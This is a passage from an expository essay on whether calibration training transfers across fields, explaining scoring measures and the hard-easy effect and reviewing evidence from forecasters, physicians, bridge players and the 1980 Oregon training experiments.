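# Does calibration training transfer between fields? Evidence from human forecasters and experts, and what it suggests for AI

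## What calibration is and what it would mean for it to transfer

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a judge states and how often the judge is right. The judge can be a weather forecaster, a physician, a student taking a quiz or a language model. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, defines it over the long run: of all the statements that someone holds to be 80% likely, 80% should turn out true. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, underconfident. A single wrong answer doesn't prove poor calibration, since a calibrated judge who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. But someone who gave 70% to 10,000 unrelated statements, of which only 25 were true, would plainly be poorly calibrated.

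Researchers measure calibration by counting successes, so they can measure it only on questions whose answers are known or will be known soon enough to score the judge. The questions on which people most want a probability often can't be checked this way, such as whether a treaty will outlast the century or whether a patient would have lived under a treatment that nobody tried. For those questions, people have to rely on a judge's good record on checkable ones. That is reasonable only if calibration transfers, meaning that a judge who has learned it on one kind of question keeps it on another.

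### Scoring a judge

Suppose a judge answers 100 questions and says how confident they are in each answer. They are 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% sure of the other 50, of which 30 are right.

Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, which here is 75% minus 65%, or 10 points. This measure is simple, but too much confidence in some answers can cancel out too little in others. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a paper on programs that sort inputs into categories, uses ECE as its main measure. The paper divides predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the example, the gap is 0.20 for half of the answers and zero for the other half, so the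 ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score is older and measures more than calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. At 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over the 100 answers is 0.245.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. The original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. On that scale the example judge scores 0.49. Some tournaments still use it, including the American geopolitical forecasting contest that Merkle and Hartman (2018) analyse in *Weighted Brier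 score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. Always answering 50% earns 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, whereas 0.25 is a respectable score on the 0-to-2 scale.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts: a calibration term, minus a discrimination term, plus an uncertainty term. For the example:

- Calibration: 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0.02
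- Discrimination: 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.65)² + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.65)² = 0.0025
- Uncertainty: 0.65 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.2275

The sum 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 equals the judge's score of 0.245. Siegert offers an easier way to read the terms in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. If someone corrected the judge's answers afterwards by changing every 90% to 70%, the true success rate, the score would improve from 0.245 to 0.225. This improvement of 0.02 is the calibration term. A judge who always said 65%, the overall share of right answers, would score 0.2275, which is the uncertainty term. The corrected judge beats this by 0.0025, which is the discrimination term.

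Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Many studies of people call it resolution. A common measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUC of 0.5. The example judge gets 0.55, so this judge's 90% answers are barely more reliable than the 60% ones.

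The judge who says 65% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow the example of a doctor who gives each newborn a 50% chance of being a boy. That forecast is right about the odds but doesn't help predict the sex of any particular baby. The table compares the original judge with the constant one and two altered versions.

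| Judge | Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% and 60% | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| Every answer lowered by 10 points | 80% and 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.55 |
| Corrected group by group | 70% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| Always the base rate | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |

The constant judge has a better Brier score than the original judge despite knowing less about which answers are right. Lowering every stated confidence by 10 points removes the average overconfidence but leaves the ECE unchanged, because the judge is now too sure of one group and not sure enough of the other. In a study that reports only overconfidence, this judge would appear fully calibrated.

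Calibration and discrimination also improve with different kinds of training. Stone and Opel asked 84 undergraduates to judge which of two periods a work of art came from. A lecture on art history improved discrimination on the hard slides, but it raised overconfidence on the easy slides from 4 to 11 points because the students overestimated how much they had learned. Performance feedback, which told students how their confidence compared with their accuracy, lowered overconfidence but had no measurable effect on discrimination.

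The weather specialists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot add discrimination. The third row of the table shows such a repair. It requires knowing that the 90% answers were right 70% of the time, and nobody knows that rate for questions whose answers can't be checked.

Murphy's split must be interpreted with care outside meteorology. He devised it for repeated forecasts of one event, such as rain, where the uncertainty term describes the climate. If the event is "my answer is right", as in the example, the uncertainty term depends on how much the judge knows. Merkle and Hartman discuss a further difficulty with tournaments that mix elections, epidemics and share prices. The base rate of "the first listed outcome" is meaningless across such questions, and relabelling the outcomes changes the calibration and discrimination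 terms.

### Why difficulty can pass for a change of field

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and colleagues report 16 experiments in which people chose between two answers and stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%. Across the experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91. People noticed that some tests were harder but adjusted their confidence too little.

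Differences in question difficulty can distort any test of transfer. Suppose the example judge answers 100 questions from an easier field and gets 45 of the 50 answers at 90% right and 30 of the 50 at 60%. The judge's overconfidence disappears, though the judge has learned nothing. A judge who lowers every answer by 10 points, which removed the overconfidence in the first field, would be underconfident by 10 points in the easier one. An experimenter who compared only the two fields might conclude that the training was specific to its subject, when the difference came from the difficulty of the questions.

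One early experiment held difficulty constant. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both halves, and their calibration was no better in their own field. They had no calibration training, so the result is not direct evidence about transfer, but it suggests that calibration may often differ between fields because the questions differ in difficulty.

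Researchers dispute how much of the hard-easy effect is psychological. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of it is an artefact. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who gets half the answers right cannot come out underconfident, and someone who gets them all right cannot come out overconfident. Random errors in using the scale therefore tend to produce overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, with the crossover near 75% correct. In a set of their own data, overconfidence fell by about 6 points for each 10-point rise in accuracy, but by only about 2 points after they corrected for the ends of the scale and for chance variation in accuracy.

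Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that the hard-easy effect appears even in a judge who is calibrated on every question. Suppose such a judge has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, states 75% confidence each time, and takes two tests of 20 questions. By luck, the judge gets 13 right on one and 17 on the other. The first test looks hard and shows 10 points of overconfidence, while the second looks easy and shows 10 points of underconfidence. Merkle shows that the effect appears whenever accuracy varies more from test to test than average confidence does, so we can learn little about a judge from the effect alone. Whatever its source, it can still mislead transfer studies because it changes calibration scores.

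The choice of questions can mislead in the same way. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results on questions that experimenters had picked with 35 on questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively. Difficulty does not explain all of this difference, since when accuracy was 65% for both types, overconfidence was still 10 points on picked questions and 5 on random ones. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, on which a sensible guess is wrong. A judge who moves from quiz questions to ordinary ones may therefore seem to improve only because the questions changed.

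### Kinds of transfer

The weakest kind of transfer is to new questions in the same field. Suppose a student trains on one set of history questions and then answers another. Good calibration on the second set shows little more than that the student didn't just memorize the first.

Calibration training transfers between fields if training in one subject, such as history, improves calibration in another, such as medicine. For the reasons above, a convincing test reports accuracy in both the training field and the new one, and preferably includes one new field that is easier than the training field and one that is harder.

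Format transfer means that practice with one way of expressing confidence improves calibration in another. For example, someone who has practised putting probabilities on answers might be asked for an interval estimate, a range that should contain the true number with a stated probability. Both formats can test the same knowledge, since one can ask for a range for the population of Brazil or for the probability that it exceeds 85 million. Yet Lichtenstein and colleagues found that 20% to 50% of true values fell outside people's ranges, when only 2% should have. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) also distinguish between field and format. They test models on new questions from the training fields, then on law and medicine, and separately on a task in which the model picks which of two questions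 it is more likely to answer correctly.

Transfer from checkable to uncheckable questions matters most in practice, but no experiment can observe it directly. Researchers can only imitate it, for instance by hiding known answers from the judge or by waiting years for a forecast to come due. Success in such a test shows that calibration survived a change of field or a long delay. Extending that result to uncheckable questions requires arguing that they resemble the tested ones in whatever causes a judge's errors. That argument needs support because, as the results on picked and random questions show, the same average confidence can be about right on one set and 9 points too high on another.

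### What training might teach

Training may improve a judge's calibration by teaching a general skill, teaching a field-specific skill or shifting the judge's bias, and each possibility leads to different expectations about the judge's calibration in a new field.

If calibration training taught a general skill, people would judge their own uncertainty better in any subject. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a theory that could explain such a skill. It holds that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. A person who learned to use that signal could apply it in both history and medicine. Their confidence should then rise in an easy new field and fall in a hard one, and their expected calibration error (ECE) should drop in both.

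A field-specific skill would consist of knowing what tends to mislead people in a particular subject, for instance that a famous city need not be a large one. Its benefits should disappear in a new field, even when the questions are equally hard. Calibration could also be partly general and partly field-specific. Steyvers and Peters report that human metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge, seems to rest partly on shared processes and partly on separate ones for perception and memory. A mixed skill would also fit the experiments in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), where training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

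A bias shift is a uniform lowering or raising of confidence, without better knowledge of which answers are right. It transfers easily and can look like a general skill, because most tests are hard enough to make people overconfident, and lower confidence helps on all of them. AUC does not distinguish a bias shift from a general skill. In the table, it is 0.55 both for the judge who lowers everything and for the one with the exact correction. A better test is a field where the judge was already calibrated or underconfident, because only a bias shift would do harm there. Stone and Opel found a possible sign of a bias shift. After performance feedback, students went from 4 points of overconfidence on easy slides to 2 points of underconfidence, although the drop was not clearly larger than among students who had no feedback.

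Calibration training would help most with uncheckable questions if it taught a general skill. A field-specific skill would help only with uncheckable questions in the field of the training. If training only shifted people's bias, the benefit would depend on whether the new questions were as hard as the old ones. Difficulty is usually measured by the share of answers people get right, which nobody can calculate for uncheckable questions.

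## Weather forecasters, bridge players and physicians

Some jobs give people years of practice at judging probabilities. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain learns within a day whether it rained. If such practice taught a general skill, these people should also judge probabilities well outside their jobs. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, write that researchers often cite weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players for their excellent calibration, and note that all three groups get timely feedback. Clinicians making diagnoses, oncologists predicting the results of clinical trials and executives predicting the stock market tend to be overconfident.

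This contrast is the main evidence that calibration is specific to a field and that feedback produces it. But the professions also differ in how hard their questions are, how often the predicted event happens and how serious a mistake is.

### Weather forecasters

Lichtenstein and colleagues trace the record back to 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, published results for 1,951 predictions, each marked to show how sure Cooke was. The "almost certain" predictions came true 98.5% of the time, the normal ones 93.8% and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. Because the marks were not probabilities, the results show discrimination but don't measure calibration.

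Professional forecasters who stated probabilities were not always well calibrated. In 1951, eight of them in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts and put the chance of rain or snow too high across most of the scale. A 1962 study of 4,138 forecasts found overconfidence, with high probabilities too high and low ones too low. The American weather service began a nationwide programme of rain probabilities in 1965. In its forecasts from April 1967 to March 1968, the average gap between the stated probability and the frequency of rain was only 3 percentage points for the first period ahead and 5 for the third, each based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed these small gaps to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities and to their making real forecasts on the job.

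How well calibrated forecasters appear can depend on what counts as rain. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, made about 6,000 forecasts for periods of six or twelve hours without a clear rule on whether a trace of rain counted. Their six-hour probabilities were very well calibrated if traces counted, but too high if they didn't. Their twelve-hour probabilities were very well calibrated if traces didn't count, but too low if they did.

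In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) tested four Denver forecasters on a less familiar task, estimating ranges for daily high and low temperatures. The forecasters averaged 26 years in the job and almost six years of giving probabilities. Two of them chose the endpoints of ranges meant to have a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the true temperature. Over 132 forecasts, the ranges contained it 45.5% and 73.5% of the time, respectively. Ranges based on the previous five years' temperatures were more than twice as wide and less well calibrated, so the forecasters' good calibration did not come from giving wide ranges.

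The other two forecasters used ranges of fixed width, 5°F and 9°F, and stated the probability that the temperature would fall inside. Their probabilities averaged 60% for the narrower range and 80% for the wider one, but the temperature fell inside only 46% and 66% of the time, so they were overconfident by 14 points on both. Since each format had only two forecasters, the difference in calibration may come from the people rather than the format. Still, colleagues in the same office, predicting the same temperatures, differed widely in calibration when the question was asked differently. If the format was responsible, good calibration can be limited to one type of question within a field.

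The Denver forecasters who chose their own ranges also adjusted too little for difficulty, as students do on quizzes. Their temperature ranges were hardly wider for forecasts 24 hours ahead than for those 12 hours ahead (6.4°F against 6.1°F for the 50% ranges). At 24 hours, the 50% ranges contained the true temperature 39% of the time, and the 75% ranges contained it 67% of the time.

Tornadoes are a harder test because they are rarer and more dangerous than rain. In *Subjective Tornado Probability Forecasts in Severe Weather Watches*, Vescio and Thompson report their own forecasts for 166 storm watches issued by the US Storm Prediction Center in 1997 and 1998. When they gave a 50% chance of at least one tornado in the watch area, a tornado occurred 47% of the time. Their Brier score was 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale. Forecasting 38% every time, the share of watches with a tornado, would have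 scored 0.24, so their forecasts also had some discrimination. They did much worse at predicting strength, as strong tornadoes occurred in only 8 of the 52 watches for which they forecast them. They gave no probabilities for strength, so those forecasts can't be scored for calibration, but the result shows how much performance can vary between two questions about the same storm.

### Bridge players

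Gideon Keren's 1987 study, *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, compared expert and amateur players. In bridge, two partnerships first bid on how many of the 13 tricks they will take. The winning bid becomes the contract, and the side that made it must take at least that many tricks. Keren asked players for the probability that the contract would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were clearly overconfident.

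Bridge fits the feedback explanation in some respects. Players get a clear result within minutes, and the next deal requires a similar judgement. Bidding also rewards good estimates, since pairs score worse if they bid too high or too low. But amateurs get the same quick results, so the speed of feedback can't by itself explain why the experts did better. The experts had probably played many more deals, and they knew more about the game. Tournament success may also favour players who judge probabilities well to begin with. Keren's comparison cannot separate these causes.

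### Physicians and clinical psychologists

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) examined physicians at an outpatient clinic as they treated patients who might have pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they responded to differences in how informative the symptoms were and seemed to use base rates correctly. This suggests that they could tell fairly well which patients were more likely to be ill, even though their probabilities were too high.

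Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* reports that the physicians also acted on their probabilities, and were more likely to diagnose pneumonia and order an X-ray when they had judged pneumonia more probable. Most seemed to have a cutoff above which they treated the patient as having the disease, though the cutoff varied widely among physicians.

AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* describes later research using written cases. Attending physicians, the senior doctors in a hospital, put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, when published evidence implied 46% to 65%. After a negative X-ray they said 50%, against 10% to 19%. Residents, who are still in training, and nurse practitioners were further from the evidence. These figures compare practitioners' estimates for invented patients with the medical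 literature, so they are not calibration scores like the weather figures, but they point in the same direction as the clinic study.

Clinical psychologists were somewhat less overconfident than undergraduates in a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe. Using personality-test profiles, 21 experienced clinicians, 23 trainees and 28 undergraduates judged whether each of 200 hospital patients had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall. The undergraduates were the most overconfident, with 70% of answers right and average confidence of 78%. But all three groups were underconfident on the easy profiles, with 87% of answers right and average confidence of 83%, so a study that used only those profiles would not have found overconfidence in any group.

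### Is feedback the cause?

The best support for the feedback explanation comes from studies that followed forecasters over time. In *Impacts of Feedback and Experience on the Quality of Subjective Probability Forecasts*, Murphy (1985) compares the first and second years of the Zierikzee experiment, a Dutch field study by Murphy and Harald Daan. Feedback on calibration proved effective, although the forecasters had also gained a year of experience. Selection does not explain such improvement well, or the good record of 1967 and 1968, because the forecasters who overstated the chance of rain in 1951 were also professionals.

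Intelligence does not seem to explain much either. Lichtenstein and colleagues compared graduate students with their usual volunteers, who were mostly undergraduates, on 73 questions of equal difficulty. The graduate students were only slightly better calibrated. The difficulty of the questions affected calibration much more.

Good calibration can also occur without any feedback. In a 1975 study by Fischhoff and Beyth, 150 Israeli students gave probabilities for events that might happen on President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as a meeting with Mao. The students had no experience with probabilities and no expertise in foreign affairs. Their 1,921 answers were still very close to perfect calibration, apart from the ends of the scale and a dip at 70%. Lichtenstein and colleagues had no explanation for this result. The students probably did well because the questions happened to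 suit their guesses. If so, a profession could also owe part of its good record to the questions it faces.

Base rates may account for part of the tornado result. During the 1990s about half of all tornado watches had at least one tornado, and Vescio and Thompson used a probability of 50% most often. A forecaster who knows how often a kind of event happens can be well calibrated by staying near that figure. This knowledge is specific to the field and comes from records as well as personal feedback. The physicians are harder to explain this way, since they appeared to use base rates correctly and still overestimated.

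The unequal consequences of mistakes are a more plausible reason for the physicians' errors. Missing a case of pneumonia does more harm than wrongly suspecting one, so physicians may overstate the probability. Similarly, people are quicker to criticize a forecaster after getting wet than after carrying an umbrella for nothing, which may be why several groups of forecasters overstated the chance of rain. Joslyn (2007) notes that experienced forecasters generally give reliable probabilities, but that some evidence points to overforecasting when safety is at issue. *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* discusses the same problem for rare and severe weather.

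A physician could allow for that harm without inflating the probability. Ebell and colleagues found that physicians evaluating acute cough were willing to test for pneumonia once its probability reached 9.5% and to treat it at 43.1%. A physician with that testing threshold can order an X-ray for a patient whose probability of pneumonia they put at 15%, and still report 15%. But the physicians in this study, too, tended to overestimate the likelihood of pneumonia.

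Pressure can also make experts underconfident. According to Kelly and Mandel, an analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts found underconfidence, which was strongest where the analysts were likely to be held most accountable. Analysts get little or no timely feedback, so a lack of feedback doesn't always lead to overconfidence. It may leave in place whatever bias the job encourages.

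The physicians in the pneumonia studies may have been overconfident despite getting prompt feedback on similar cases. If they X-rayed mainly the patients they thought likely to be ill, they should have seen many clear X-rays in the cases where they were too confident, and lowered their estimates. Perhaps they took a clear X-ray as good news about the patient rather than as a failed forecast. Physicians also rarely write down a probability beforehand and compare it with the results of a hundred cases, whereas the weather service keeps such records. If this explanation is right, good calibration depends on comparing stated probabilities with outcomes over many cases, and quick results alone may do little. Studies of professions can't settle the question because nobody assigned people at random to forecasting or medicine. Training experiments that give feedback to some people and not to others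 can test it more directly.

### Outside the expert's own field

If calibration were a general skill, experts who are well calibrated at work should also be well calibrated on general-knowledge questions. Because of the hard-easy effect, a fair comparison would need general-knowledge questions about as difficult as the ones the experts face at work.

*Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, 1977) held difficulty equal but tested a different kind of expert, psychology graduate students. The students were no better calibrated in their own field, but they don't routinely state probabilities and see the results, so they may have had no good calibration to carry over. The study is evidence against the idea that expertise alone produces calibration in a field, but it does not show what years of scored forecasts would do.

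Knowledge can still improve calibration by making questions easier. In another experiment from the same research, people judged whether a European or an American had handwritten a piece of text. Those who first studied ten samples labelled by origin got 71% right, compared with 51% for those who studied unlabelled samples, and were much better calibrated. The labels contained no information about confidence. The improvement came with knowledge of handwriting, and nothing in the result suggests that it would help with any other subject.

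### Confidence as a personal trait

Other evidence suggests that overconfidence depends partly on the person, not only on the field. In *Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask* (1999), Joshua Klayman and colleagues reported three experiments designed to separate real bias from statistical artefacts. Some people were consistently more overconfident than others across many subjects. Overconfidence also varied with the subject of the questions, and difficulty did not explain the variation.

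Research on metacognition is similarly mixed, though it often measures discrimination rather than calibration. Marion Rouault and colleagues reviewed such studies, and Audrey Mazancieux and colleagues gave the same people several kinds of task. Both groups conclude that discrimination is partly general and partly specific to the type of task. Someone who can tell a reliable memory from an unreliable one has some advantage in judging their own perceptions, but the advantage is too small to predict how well they will do.

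A low correlation between people's calibration scores in two fields is weak evidence that the skills are separate, unless the tests are long or the researchers correct for noise in individual scores. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a judge who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. On a test of 100 questions, this judge could have as much as a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. If two short tests each measure a person this poorly, the scores will barely agree even when the underlying ability is the same.

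A person's confidence can be biased in the same way across fields and still be more accurate in one field than in another. In an invented example, two judges answer questions in two fields and get the same share right in each.

| Field | Judge | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Cautious | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Weather | Bold | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 0.60 |
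| Medicine | Cautious | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 0.55 |
| Medicine | Bold | 60% | 85% | 25 points | 0.70 |

The bold judge is 10 points more confident than the cautious one in both fields, so a researcher who correlated people's confidence across fields would find a stable trait. But both judges are 15 points more overconfident in medicine than in weather. The correlation would not show this, because it depends only on how people differ from one another. The judges also differ in discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The cautious judge is better at it in weather and the bold judge is better at it in medicine, perhaps because each knows which signs to trust in that field.

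The two components should respond differently to training. If both judges learned to lower their confidence by 10 points, the habit could carry over from one field to the other. The bold judge would then be calibrated on average in weather but still 15 points overconfident in medicine, and the cautious judge would become underconfident in weather. Learning which signs to trust in weather would raise a judge's AUC there, but the judge would have to learn the signs for medicine separately.

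## The Oregon training experiments of 1980

Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an early experiment on calibration training, published in 1958 by the psychologists Joe and Pauline Adams. In each of five sessions, 14 people judged whether 156 pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and stated their confidence in each answer. After every session, the Adamses showed the participants tallies and graphs comparing their confidence with their accuracy. The average gap between the two was 48% smaller in the fifth session than in the first, and 13 of the 14 people improved. Six others saw only a count of how often they had used each confidence level, and their gap grew by 36%.

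Adams and Adams (1961) added a test of transfer in *Realism of confidence judgments*. On the first day, people estimated the percentage of blue dots among blue and red ones. On the second and fourth days they judged whether general statements were true, and on the third they lifted weights blindfolded. Eight people received calibration feedback on these tasks and eight did not. On the fifth day, both groups judged 256 word pairs, a task neither had practised. The group with feedback had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, although the benefit was weaker than on the training tasks.

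The training covered perception, knowledge and movement, so the benefit transferred between very different kinds of task. But the result doesn't show what the eight people had learned. If the word pairs were hard enough to make most people overconfident, a habit of stating lower confidence would have been enough to produce the improvement. The experiment also had little influence at first. None of the other authors whom Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed in 1976 had cited it.

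### Eleven sessions or three

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff studied this question at Decision Research, a branch of the firm Perceptronics, in Eugene, Oregon. Their *Training for calibration* reports two experiments. In the first, people answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. According to Stone and Opel, people received a graph of their calibration and scores on measures such as overconfidence after each session, and discussed them with a researcher for 5 to 10 minutes.

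The researchers never told participants which answers were right. This was a good design for studying transfer because participants couldn't improve by learning the subject, so anything they learned had to be about their confidence.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. They therefore cut the training to three sessions in the second experiment and found the same pattern. The two experiments trained 24 people in all.

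People improved quickly and then leveled off, which suggests that they mainly changed how they used the probability scale. Someone who sees on a single graph that their "certain" answers are wrong 15% of the time can immediately start saying "certain" less often. Learning to tell real knowledge from a misleading sense of familiarity should take longer, so ten more sessions should have helped. But people may instead have leveled off because they had already corrected their largest error and had little left to gain.

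The benefit of training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, and eleven sessions produced no broader transfer than three. A bias shift would explain these mixed results better than a fully general or purely field-specific skill would, if people were overconfident on some of the tasks and not on others. A fully general skill should have helped on every task, and people had received no answers from which to learn a field-specific one.

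The gains may also have been modest because about a third of the people seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before the training. They had little room to improve on those tasks, so the average improvement may understate the benefit to those who needed the training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did not claim to know why the training worked so well, or why it sometimes failed to carry over.

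### The follow-up test

Later in 1980, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared three groups on a new 500-question test in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* The trained group was 15 people from the earlier experiments. Most had completed the three-session training three to six months before, and the others had completed the long version a year before. The untrained group was 12 people who had answered a job listing at the University of Oregon. The third group was eight people who knew the research on overconfidence: Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, two of their assistants and four other psychologists who studied probability judgements.

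Participants answered questions about which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, and which of two historical events came first. The researchers' secretaries took the questions from almanacs, with instructions to avoid any that most people would get wrong. For each question, participants chose an answer and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right.

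| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Overconfidence | +.057 | −.029 | −.068 |
| Calibration error | .0118 | .0055 | .0100 |
| Answers given at 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those answers right | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. Its square root gives a typical gap of about 11 percentage points for the untrained group, 7 for the trained group and 10 for the researchers. The trained group was significantly better calibrated than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

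The researchers and the untrained people had calibration errors of similar size, but all eight researchers were underconfident, while 11 of the 12 untrained people were overconfident. In the trained group, five people were overconfident and ten were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought that the researchers had been so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. They cited, as evidence that the researchers had changed, an earlier test of 19 Oregon Research Institute employees who had similar backgrounds but knew nothing about calibration. Those employees were severely overconfident.

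The authors found this moderately encouraging because it suggested that people could learn from other people's mistakes. They wrote that a reader who knew about both overconfidence and overcorrection should be able to do well, and they offered to analyse the results of the first 40 readers who took up the challenge.

The trained group's good score shows that the benefit of a few sessions can last for months. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because the test used general-knowledge questions in the same format as the training, and the people who had done the 11 sessions had already seen all 500 questions, though without the answers. Eight of the 24 trained people did not take part, and they may have been those who gained least from the training.

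The groups also received different instructions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked the trained people and the researchers, but not the untrained people, to be as well calibrated as possible. This probably made little difference. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on the project, describes another experiment in which extensive instructions on calibration had no observable effect on people's performance.

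### Sensitivity to difficulty

The follow-up also measured how much each person's confidence changed with the difficulty of the questions. Earlier studies had usually called a question hard if many participants got it wrong. That exaggerates the hard-easy effect, because some questions end up in the hard group through bad luck. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff instead sorted the questions before looking at any answers. Each question involved two numbers, such as two populations, and they assumed it was harder if the numbers were closer together. They divided the larger number by the smaller and put the 250 questions with the highest ratios in the easy half. The method worked well, as people got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones.

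They then calculated a sensitivity ratio for each person:

sensitivity = (average confidence on easy questions − average confidence on hard questions) ÷ (share right on easy questions − share right on hard questions)

The ratio is 1 for a person whose confidence rises as much as their accuracy from the hard half to the easy half, and 0 for a person who is equally confident on both. The average ratio was .37 for the untrained group, .30 for the trained group and .60 for the researchers. Accuracy rose by about 24 points from the hard half to the easy half, so a person with the untrained group's average ratio would become 9 points more confident, compared with 7 points at the trained group's ratio and 14 points at the researchers' ratio.

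This ratio is useful because a bias shift leaves it unchanged. If someone lowers every answer by 10 points, average confidence falls equally on both halves, so the difference between them stays the same. (In practice the scale stops at 50%, so low answers can't fall as far.) The trained group was less overconfident than the untrained group but no more sensitive to difficulty, which is what a bias shift would produce. The small difference between .37 and .30 was not statistically significant. The test showed no sign of improved sensitivity, but it could have missed a modest improvement because the groups were small and individual ratios ranged from almost zero to above .6.

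The researchers' higher ratio may not have come from reading the research. The differences between the researchers and each of the other groups were clearly significant, and only two untrained people and three trained people were more sensitive than the least sensitive researcher. But the researchers had chosen to study probability judgements and knew more of the answers, and nobody had measured their sensitivity before they read the research.

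Perceptronics later gave a different account of the same test. According to its final report, the researchers were no more sensitive to differences in their knowledge than the untrained people, and their calibration curves were just as flat. The researchers could have had flat curves and still had a higher sensitivity ratio, because a calibration curve shows how accuracy rises with stated confidence, while the ratio shows how confidence rises from hard questions to easy ones. But the claim that they were no more sensitive conflicts with the 1980 figures, which are a better guide because they measure the response to difficulty directly. Neither account reports any gain in sensitivity for the trained group.

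Even the researchers had some knowledge that they did not notice or did not trust. A probability of 50% should mean a pure guess. On the easy questions, five of the researchers gave this answer 19% of the time, and 65% of those answers were right. Misunderstanding the scale does not explain this, because the researchers knew exactly what 50% meant.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that people could easily become fully sensitive to difficulty. People usually judge a question easy because they feel certain of the answer, so its apparent difficulty adds no separate information. To correct for difficulty, they would have to ask how sure they felt, and then whether that feeling is misleading on this kind of question. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff both had above-average ratios, even among the researchers, but they had not consciously used any such method and could not explain their success.

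### A test that suited the trained group

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then questioned their main result. If confidence responds too little to difficulty, each group should have one level of difficulty at which its average confidence happens to match its accuracy. A group can therefore look well calibrated because its test was close to that level.

A line drawn between each group's average overconfidence on the hard and easy halves of the test gave an estimate of where its overconfidence would be zero. The untrained group should be best calibrated on a test where it gets about 78% of answers right, the trained group at 63% and the researchers at 58%.

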